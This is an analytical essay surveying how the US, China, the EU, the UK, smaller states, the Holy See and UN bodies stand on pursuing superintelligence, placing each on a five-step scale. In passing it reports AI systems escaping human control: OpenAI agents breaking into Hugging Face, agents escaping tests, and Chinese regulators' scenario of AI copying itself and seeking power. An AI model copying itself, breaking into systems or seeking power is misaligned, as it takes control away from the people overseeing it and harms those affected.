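Trump had explained his reasons the day before, on a weekend trip to Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation might be needed but didn't say what kind. He blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen", as *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports.

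Trump's objection is to who holds the technology. An American lead would satisfy him completely, and he doesn't accept that the technology would be dangerous in American hands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same complaint in more detail on 20 November, when he told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

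Bessent's argument is reasonable if someone will build these systems whatever the United States does. The administration could test that assumption by asking China to stop too. Instead, on the day of his September summit with Xi, Trump said of the whole subject, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

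Trump has sounded less certain since then. In November he said of superintelligence, "It may be too super," which *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) used as a headline. Trump has rarely suggested that AI could be too powerful whoever owns it, though he said nearly the same thing on 4 December. But given the renaming order, he may have been joking about the name or worrying about today's models. His call in December to be "a little bit careful" implies that development will continue.

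The United States therefore stays at step two, silence. Although the administration uses the word "superintelligence" every day, its officials have not taken a position on machines that far exceed people. "Whoever wins AI wins" rules out steps four and five. The September accord with AI companies and its outside audits could begin a case for step three, managing risks, but those measures are about AI in general. Step one, open pursuit, would fit only if the administration used "Super Intelligence" in its ordinary technical sense and kept its slogan about winning the race for it.

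### The Sanders–Casar bill

Some members of Congress object to the pursuit of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), which is hostile to the bill. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

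A law like this would put the United States close to step five, because it would prohibit superintelligence instead of licensing it and would bind American companies first. But it is only a proposal, and it contradicts the policy of the president who would have to sign it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, which may help the sponsors get a hearing, but overriding a veto would still take two-thirds of both chambers.

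Casar has already turned to a narrower goal. In November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban might be easier to write into law, since it would prohibit a type of experiment without requiring anyone to measure how intelligent a system is. It would also affect work that AI companies are doing now, so they would probably fight it harder than a ban on something that doesn't exist yet.

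### What Beijing objects to

China's oldest complaint is about monopoly. *在“全球合作的交响”中推动人工智能发展* (翟, 2026) quotes Xi as saying at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should not be one country's solo but a symphony of global cooperation. Li Qiang had also objected to exclusivity a year earlier, and wider participation would satisfy both objections.

Beijing also objects, more quietly, to who would hold the technology. Chinese critics of the September slowdown proposal saw it as an American attempt to stay ahead. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His warning is nearly the same as Bessent's, with the countries reversed.

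The complaint about loss of control is newer, and China's regulators have stated it in surprisingly specific terms. The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document issued under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another Reuters report, describes how the scenario developed:

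- The first version, from September 2024, could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. It might then compete with humans for control.
- The September 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

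An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The third version came out in September 2026. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said this version names both loss of control and malicious users as risks. He welcomed its direction but thought China still had to develop the approach.

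A system that leaps in intelligence and then competes with humanity for control would be a superintelligence, even if it is not called one. China's July 2025 plan leaves out loss of control, although the country's own regulator had described it ten months earlier in the first version of the framework.

Officials have begun to turn the principle into rules for AI agents. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behavior by an agent. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These requirements are useful, but they assume that companies will keep making agents more capable.

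"Control" can also mean political control. Chen's essay listed six main risks from AI, including one to regime security, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue agents (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). She is probably right about the priorities, but a scenario in which AI copies itself and seeks power is hard to explain as a worry about public order.

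### Whether "always under human control" amounts to a ban

Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control could be read as an implicit ban on superintelligence. A government that took this principle literally would have to forbid anyone to build a superintelligent system if nobody knew how to control it, and researchers have not shown that such control is possible.

The best way to test whether a state rejects the pursuit of superintelligence is to ask who has to justify themselves, as Tannenwald did with nuclear weapons. Under a real prohibition, a company would have to prove that its system was controllable before building it. Chinese companies don't appear to face that requirement. Alibaba announced a route to superintelligence and then let a model improve itself for a month, without any known penalty. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI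 scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

The principle is therefore a condition on how people build advanced AI. It would rule out a superintelligence that had escaped control, but it allows companies to try to build one that stays under control.

### The Qiushi essay

The Party journal *Qiushi* published the strongest Chinese warning on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The article is titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026).

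The essay describes deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. According to the essay, it is more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

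An "intelligence explosion" usually means runaway recursive self-improvement. The Chinese phrase is looser, and some readers in China take it to mean a "burst" of intelligence, as jacquesthibs notes. "Explosion" fits the rest of the essay better, because an earlier paragraph describes the most advanced agents as continually evolving by themselves, with abilities that existing tests can't predict.

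The essay doesn't ask anyone to stop. It calls for "red lines" on safety without specifying them, and in the same sentence asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. It also proposes monitoring, early warning, emergency response and shared tools for finding flaws and deepfakes.

It also recommends that countries start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is sensible diplomacy between rivals, but it leaves the threat to human survival until last. An author who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would presumably choose a different order. The essay ends by comparing AI to a magnificent horse that people must learn to ride.

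Much of the text is about inequality. According to World Bank figures it cites, a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of AI venture capital. It criticizes unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. It complains about monopoly in all three parts but warns about survival in one sentence.

It's harder to say how far the essay speaks for China's leaders. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay quotes Xi on governance and repeats his demand for human control, but does not attribute the warning about survival to him. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen three days later didn't go that far either.

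The warning was evidently acceptable to the Party, though. On 27 November, eight days after the summit, the journal's website republished the first part of the essay as a separate article, including the sentence about survival. The commentary on the 2025 framework had used similar language. The essay is best treated as an approved opinion that Chinese officials can now cite safely, but that does not commit the government to anything.

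This evidence puts China at step three, managing risks. The strongest support is Xi's statement in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi was speaking about AI in general, but the safety framework shows that his government has considered a sudden leap beyond human abilities and called for safeguards in response. China has therefore moved one step beyond its July 2025 plan. A stricter reader could keep it at step two because these texts describe superintelligence without naming it. China cannot be placed at step four, because Beijing dismissed the call for a slowdown.

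### The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In May, in Beijing, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* It would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's July article *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials and focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. The Americans proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

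Beijing had rejected a slowdown, but Xi used the Washington summit to urge safeguards and human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had therefore been only partly right when he described leaving AI alone as China's position too.

The White House published the results late on 25 September. They included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Nobody explained what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but quotes analysts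 who valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Michael Kratsios soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control".

The third meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, lasted about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. At the meeting, Trump opposed global regulation because it could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

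Trump sounded more accommodating the next day, saying that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". According to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by Trump's account, they discussed superintelligence with great interest but didn't discuss how to define it. Because Trump uses the term loosely, they could have been talking about any kind of AI.

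The Chinese record supports only part of the American story:

| Subject | American account | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Announces the deal with the words "artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Joint guardrails, November | Trump says both leaders agreed to some | Not mentioned |
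| Military decisions, November | Bessent says both leaders agreed that people must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general, November | Bessent mentions it only for military use | Xi says AI must always remain under it |

The September entries in the Chinese column come from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Beijing did not adopt the new name, but its foreign ministry said that it "respects" Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). In the official report on Shenzhen, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi talks about artificial intelligence, while Trump asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

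The omission of the guardrails matters more than the omission of the name. Xi had been asking for human control of AI since July, so his officials had a good reason to publicize an American promise of it. Their silence suggests that the two sides reached a spoken understanding rather than a text that either could be held to. Or Beijing may have stayed silent because it doesn't like to publish anything about its armed forces. The guardrails themselves would not have embarrassed China, whose deputy UN representative had urged governments in September to be cautious with military AI.

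Even the American account is vague. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military" actions, a much smaller category that might not cover a drone that picks its own target in a minor clash. Neither government has explained how the rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Are the guardrails the start of a norm?

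Norms can start with narrow agreements between rivals, and some evidence suggests that this one could grow. In mid-September Trump thought the country needed no guardrail except himself, but two months later he was claiming credit for joint guardrails, a small shift in who has to justify their position. Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the military rule. If he means it, the rule should hold even when one side falls behind.

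Miailhe makes the best case for starting small. European integration grew from French and German cooperation on coal and steel after the Second World War. The United States and China could similarly begin by detecting AI incidents and responding to them together, then move on to harder problems such as the race to superintelligence. He also argues that declaring a red line is not enough, because each side needs a way to check that the other is staying behind it. An incident channel could help, because officials on both sides would have to agree on what an AI system must not do and would learn how the other side investigates violations.

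But the Cold War is a less hopeful comparison. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It made an accidental war less likely, but their combined nuclear arsenals still roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. They also signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Testing moved underground, and public protest faded once the fallout declined. Safety measures can make a race easier to continue, because they prevent the accidents that might have turned people against it.

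The guardrails also restrict how AI is used, not whether superintelligence is built. A country could build superintelligence and still follow the rule on human involvement in military decisions, as long as an officer approved each major attack. The nuclear taboo has the same limit. A superintelligent system could also make the approval meaningless, because an officer who can't follow its reasoning and has repeatedly seen it be right will probably approve what it recommends.

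The people who announced the guardrails didn't present them as a limit on development. Bessent praised the military rule and the American lead in the same interview. Kratsios has ruled out anything like a global authority, and Washington tightened its chip controls the same week as the summit. The Chinese *Qiushi* essay combines red lines with room to experiment.

So the guardrails are much more likely to be rules for continuing the race than the start of a norm against bids for superintelligence. They are still worth having, since a misunderstanding over an AI-run cyberattack could do enormous damage long before anyone builds superintelligence. Better evidence of a norm would be a joint promise not to run a particular kind of experiment. The obvious candidate is recursive self-improvement without human supervision, because *Qiushi* has warned about where it could lead and Casar wants to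 outlaw it. Such a promise would move both governments to step four. They could discuss it in December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

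## Other governments and international bodies on superintelligence

A search up to 5 December 2026 found no head of government, minister or national delegation calling for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The search covered speeches at the UN General Assembly and Security Council in September 2025 and September 2026, joint declarations by national leaders, a British bill to ban superintelligence and the government's reply, papal statements, and the main AI laws and policies of the larger powers. It did not cover every national AI strategy or every parliament, so it could have missed a call from a smaller state.

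People outside government have asked states for a ban. On 23 September 2026, the day the Security Council met to discuss losing control of AI, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act before another warning shot. Many governments were already worried because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, but they asked for control over advanced AI and did not address a ban.

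### The call from Norway and Finland

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries at launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

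*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders want mandatory testing of models before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

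This institution would be much stronger than WAICO, whose treaty has no known provision for verification. But the leaders propose only that states meet when a developer crosses a threshold, and the developer could keep working in the meantime. If states agreed in advance that a developer must stop on crossing the threshold, the proposal would reach step four of the scale, restraint if others also hold back.

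Testing before deployment also leaves a large gap, because a company might never deploy its most capable model and instead use it internally to build the next one. Alibaba did this kind of internal work during its month of self-improvement runs.

The leaders' call does not mention superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) nevertheless presented the week's speeches as a call to rein in the "superintelligence race". Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He also demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement, a demand that does not appear in the leaders' text.

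None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the launch list. India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were also missing, though the call stayed open and some may have joined later. The countries on the list don't divide neatly into those close to Washington and those close to Beijing. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had signed the WAICO agreement two months earlier.

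Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa also belong to the nuclear prohibition treaty, so they have already accepted a ban that applies to everyone and could have proposed one for superintelligence. But a joint text has to suit all its signatories, and some of them may privately have favored going further.

### France, Canada and the Paris declaration

France has done as much as any government to put loss of control on the diplomatic agenda, though it did not sign the call at its launch. It used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the September meeting, and on 9 November it joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in a declaration in Paris. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had also signed the September call.

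The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the signatories' "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence". They want that AI to be safe and "widely available to all". They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which would cover misuse in cyberattacks and weapons as well as risks from growing autonomy, "including loss of control". They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare them.

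Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI signed alongside the governments. OpenAI is unlikely to have signed a text that made its own pursuit of AGI illegitimate. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, signed for his nonprofit LawZero, which suggests that people who are very worried about AI also saw some value in the promises.

The declaration would be a real advance on voluntary testing if governments carried it out. Throughout a model's life, developers would have to meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation. But the declaration assumes that development will continue.

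### Britain's answer to a direct question

Most governments have never had to say whether they would ban superintelligence, but Britain's has. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of such systems, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Three days later more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They came from all the main parties.

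The lawmakers also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". That would have taken Britain close to step five, since Sobel wants a framework in which nobody can create superintelligent AI.

The government replied that it did not support the bill and that a ban was not the right approach. This isn't an endorsement of building superintelligence, since a government can oppose a bill over its definitions or because a British ban would not bind American companies. But ministers who thought the pursuit was illegitimate could have said so while objecting to the drafting.

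Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets a member without a government post make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government help. The second reading, when members debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November.

The British government already tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute. Because it does this and has refused a ban, Britain is at step three, managing risks.

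### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules of any government for powerful models. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU's market or society. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also add models trained with fewer calculations if they are similarly powerful.

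The developer of such a model then has four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its equipment against cyberattack

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

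An official code of practice from July 2025 describes how a company can comply. Companies that adopt the code must always consider loss of control, along with harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and are not supposed to proceed with a model that exceeds that level.

These rules do not prohibit superintelligence, because the training threshold brings duties but sets no upper limit. A developer that used a thousand times as much computing power would face the same four duties. If it could show that the risks were acceptable, it could sell in Europe a system that far surpassed people at nearly everything.

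Like Xi's demand for human control, the duties could in practice ban superintelligence if nobody can show that such a system is controllable. But each company writes its own criteria and makes the first assessment, and convincing evidence of control would remove the obstacle. The Act also largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, and it does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, which would probably include a state's attempt to build superintelligence.

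The EU AI Act bans outright some practices that European lawmakers consider wrong, such as social scoring and systems that harm people by manipulating them, but it does not prohibit pursuing superintelligence.

### India, Brazil, Japan, Russia and the Gulf states

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, came closer to the subject than most leaders in his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and answered that only humans hold the key to their shared future. He offered reassurance but proposed no limit on such machines. India belongs at step two because Modi spent only one sentence on other people's worries and didn't state a position of his own.

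Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hosted the July 2025 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for the very rich. Brazil later signed the WAICO agreement, which is consistent with wanting a larger share of the technology.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use, contains no penalties and does not mention superintelligence. Its government wants Japan to be the friendliest country in the world for developing and using AI. Japanese money is also reportedly funding the power plant at OpenAI's campus in Ohio, so Japan is helping a company that talks openly about AGI, although the Japanese government has not stated a view on that goal.

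Russia's delegate said at the Security Council in September 2025 that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and worried that rich countries would gain most, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In 2017, President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" expresses nearly the same concern about who holds the technology.

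The Gulf states are divided. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, and Bahrain also signed the Paris declaration. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state-owned fund, co-founded MGX, which invests in Stargate. The Emirates are asking for human control of frontier AI while helping to pay for data centers that some of their partners want to use for AGI. These positions are consistent if the aim is to build AGI safely, but the investment would make little sense for a government that thought nobody should build it. Saudi Arabia did not sign the call at launch, and the search found no Saudi statement on superintelligence.

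### Small and middle-sized states

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the UN Security Council debate in September 2025, compared AI to a tiger cub, an image he borrowed from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Lee warned that the cub might grow into "a predator that devours us", but said it might also become a beloved companion. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, he also recalled that the UN's central concern at its founding was the new threat of nuclear weapons. Someone could use the nuclear comparison to argue for a ban, but Lee also thought AI could turn out well.

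Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote on 22 September 2026 that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Xi uses almost the same words. Wong also wanted Singapore to use AI effectively for its people, so he, like Xi, treats human control as a condition on development.

Poorer countries had different complaints. At the 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of the world's data storage and processing capacity. He objected to Africa "being transformed into a lab rat" for AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that earlier inventions, such as gunpowder, had brought suffering to Africans. He wanted global rules to limit the harm from a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power over the rest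 of the world".

Sierra Leone's minister asked for governance, but the minister's argument could also support a ban. If Africans have reason to expect the worst from inventions that others control, they have good reason to want nobody to invent superintelligence. However, most of the African speakers that the United Nations quotes were at least as worried about being left behind as about the harm AI could do.

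### The Holy See

Of the governments considered here, the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, comes closest to arguing against the pursuit of superintelligence itself. It has no AI industry to protect, is a permanent observer at the UN, and was among the first to join the nuclear prohibition treaty.

The Vatican is also unusual in having used the word "superintelligence". *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note from January 2025 under Pope Francis, mentions that some people think AGI could lead to superintelligence, and that some welcome this while others fear it could eclipse the human person, without settling the matter.

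Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has made AI one of the main subjects of his papacy. He discussed it at length in an encyclical (a formal letter to the whole Church), *Magnifica Humanitas*, and in May 2026 he asked world leaders for global rules (The News International, *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight*, 2026). In July the Holy See urged more international cooperation (The Catholic Herald, *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*). In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, 2026). These are mostly complaints about power and inequality, like Brazil's or Sierra Leone's.

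Leo went further on 30 October 2026, writing that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI and, "when necessary, reject its applications" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an "exceptionally powerful" one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

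The second statement describes what critics fear about superintelligence and contradicts the assumption behind the race, that the most powerful system is the one worth having. Leo's ranking implies that people should prefer a weaker system if superintelligence can't be controlled.

But this ranking does not prohibit anything, and it would not count against a superintelligence that people could control. "Applications" usually means uses of a technology, and "when necessary" leaves each case open. In the same message, Leo did ask for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, ahead of talks in Geneva.

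Wysocki (2026) reports in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the American argument over one in September 2026. A general pause would fit step four better than step five, because a pause is temporary. The Holy See's position best fits step three, with a leaning toward four. Its moral language could support a ban if this pope or a future one drew that conclusion.

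### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two AI bodies that have no power to forbid anything. One of them is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts serve in a personal capacity. They review the evidence in a yearly report, and their co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, can update the Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript.

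The panel's mandate limits what it can say about superintelligence. The mandate covers only non-military AI, and the panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The experts can tell governments that a system might escape human control, but the decision to ban building such a system belongs to governments.

States disagreed more openly in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China supported the panel, so this was one of the few AI questions on which the United States and China formally voted on opposite sides.

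The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its first high-level meeting was in New York on 25 September 2025, a day after the United States rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Geneva session followed in July 2026. The meetings end with a summary by the chairs, so nobody has to vote for or against a position on superintelligence.

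Loss of control has come up at the UN much more clearly than superintelligence. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September 2026, which warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The brief was about existing agents. The next day, Trump told the Assembly that "superintelligence is no exception" to the challenges of new technology, but he was using the word as his new name for AI. Borenstein notes that the leaders who spoke after him didn't adopt it.

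### The Security Council and Guterres

The Security Council is the only UN body that could, in theory, impose a ban on every country. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei told members that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and that Sam Altman asked for international cooperation.

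Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, and argued that they could slow down. But he asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI, which would let approved developers continue. He spoke as an expert adviser, so his statement doesn't count as any government's position.

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a binding resolution. The American delegate had told the Council a year earlier that fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" endangered progress, so a resolution against superintelligence would almost certainly fail.

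Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for "the responsible pacing of AI", the closest a senior UN official has come to supporting a slowdown. He has been much firmer about lethal autonomous weapons and wants a treaty to ban those that operate without human control. His support for that ban makes it more significant that he hasn't used the word "ban" in his remarks on the most advanced models.

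In 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as examples of countries agreeing on rules for dangerous technology, according to a UN transcript. The two examples suggest quite different policies for superintelligence, since aviation rules exist so that more people can fly safely, while nuclear agreements bar most countries from having the weapon at all.

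### Where each government stands

The table uses each government's most relevant statement from 2025 or 2026. It places a government at step three if its officials have asked for safeguards against losing control of the most advanced AI. Britain is also at step three because its officials have refused a ban while testing such models. This standard is generous, since few of the statements mention superintelligence. A stricter reader would move most of the governments at step three to step two.

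| Government | Who spoke, and when | Position | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen, 21 September 2026 | AI must stay under human control; binding duties for powerful models | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Government reply to lawmakers, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence is not the right approach | 3 |
| France | Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Build advanced AI safely and manage the risk of losing control | 3 |
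| Canada | Mark Carney, 21 September and 9 November 2026 | Human control, with common testing | 3 |
| Norway and Finland | Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb, 21 September 2026 | A possible institution to convene states at capability thresholds | 3 |
| Singapore | Lawrence Wong, 22 September 2026 | AI must always stay under human control | 3 |
| Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates | Foreign ministers, 21 September 2026 | Human control and mandatory testing | 3 |
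| South Korea | Lee Jae Myung, 24 September 2025 | AI may become a predator or a companion | 2 or 3 |
| India | Narendra Modi, 11 February 2025 | Some fear smarter machines, but people hold the key to their future | 2 |
| Brazil | Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, July 2025 | AI must not be the privilege of a few | 2 |
| Japan | AI law, May 2025 | Make Japan the friendliest country for AI | 2 |
| Russia | UN delegate, 24 September 2025 | AI brings large economic gains, shared unequally | 2 |
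| Saudi Arabia | No statement found | None on superintelligence | 2 |
| Holy See | Pope Leo XIV, 30 October 2026 | Reliable AI is worth more than powerful AI that nobody can control | 3, leaning toward 4 |

### Why no government has gone further

Some governments probably don't believe that anyone will build superintelligence soon. Modi's reassurance and a Russian argument based on ordinary economic forecasts both seem to reflect this view. Such disbelief was easier in 2025, though Bengio had already told the Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. By September 2026, 22 leaders were repeating warnings that AI might develop faster than anyone could manage its risks. But they were reacting to agents that had already escaped from tests, and a minister can take those seriously while still considering superintelligence far-fetched.

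Dependence on American or Chinese technology explains why governments rarely threaten to enforce their demands better than it explains which governments speak out. The Holy See, which has the least to lose by offending suppliers, has gone furthest, which fits the explanation. But Norway, Finland, Canada and the Netherlands all rely heavily on American technology companies, and they still asked for mandatory testing the day before Trump rejected any "globalist scheme". Russia can't legally buy the best American chips, yet it hasn't condemned superintelligence. Enforcement is harder for dependent countries. Aguirre wants countries to shut unsafe AI companies out of their markets, which would seriously harm a country whose hospitals and offices use those companies' models.

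Governments' own statements most strongly support the explanation that they hope to share in AI's benefits. A government that expects AI to make its country richer has a reason not to call superintelligence illegitimate. The September call is for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access", and the Paris signatories want advanced AI to be available to everyone. Algeria and Sierra Leone want a say in the technology and a fairer share of it. France and Canada, which both signed the Paris declaration, also have their own developers, Mistral AI and Cohere.

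This explanation also has a weakness, because most of the benefits governments mention don't require superintelligence. Aguirre argues that people could have controllable AI tools that cure diseases without racing to replace humans. A government could accept that argument, ask for wide access to such tools and reject anything beyond them. No government in the table has done so, perhaps because there is no agreed line between useful AI and superintelligence, and a badly drawn ban could block systems a country wants.

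Britain could test how much that uncertainty matters when it chairs the G20 in 2027. If Burnham changed his mind and proposed a ban on narrowly defined superintelligence, with guaranteed access to all less capable AI, governments that refused would need a reason other than fear of missing out on useful AI.
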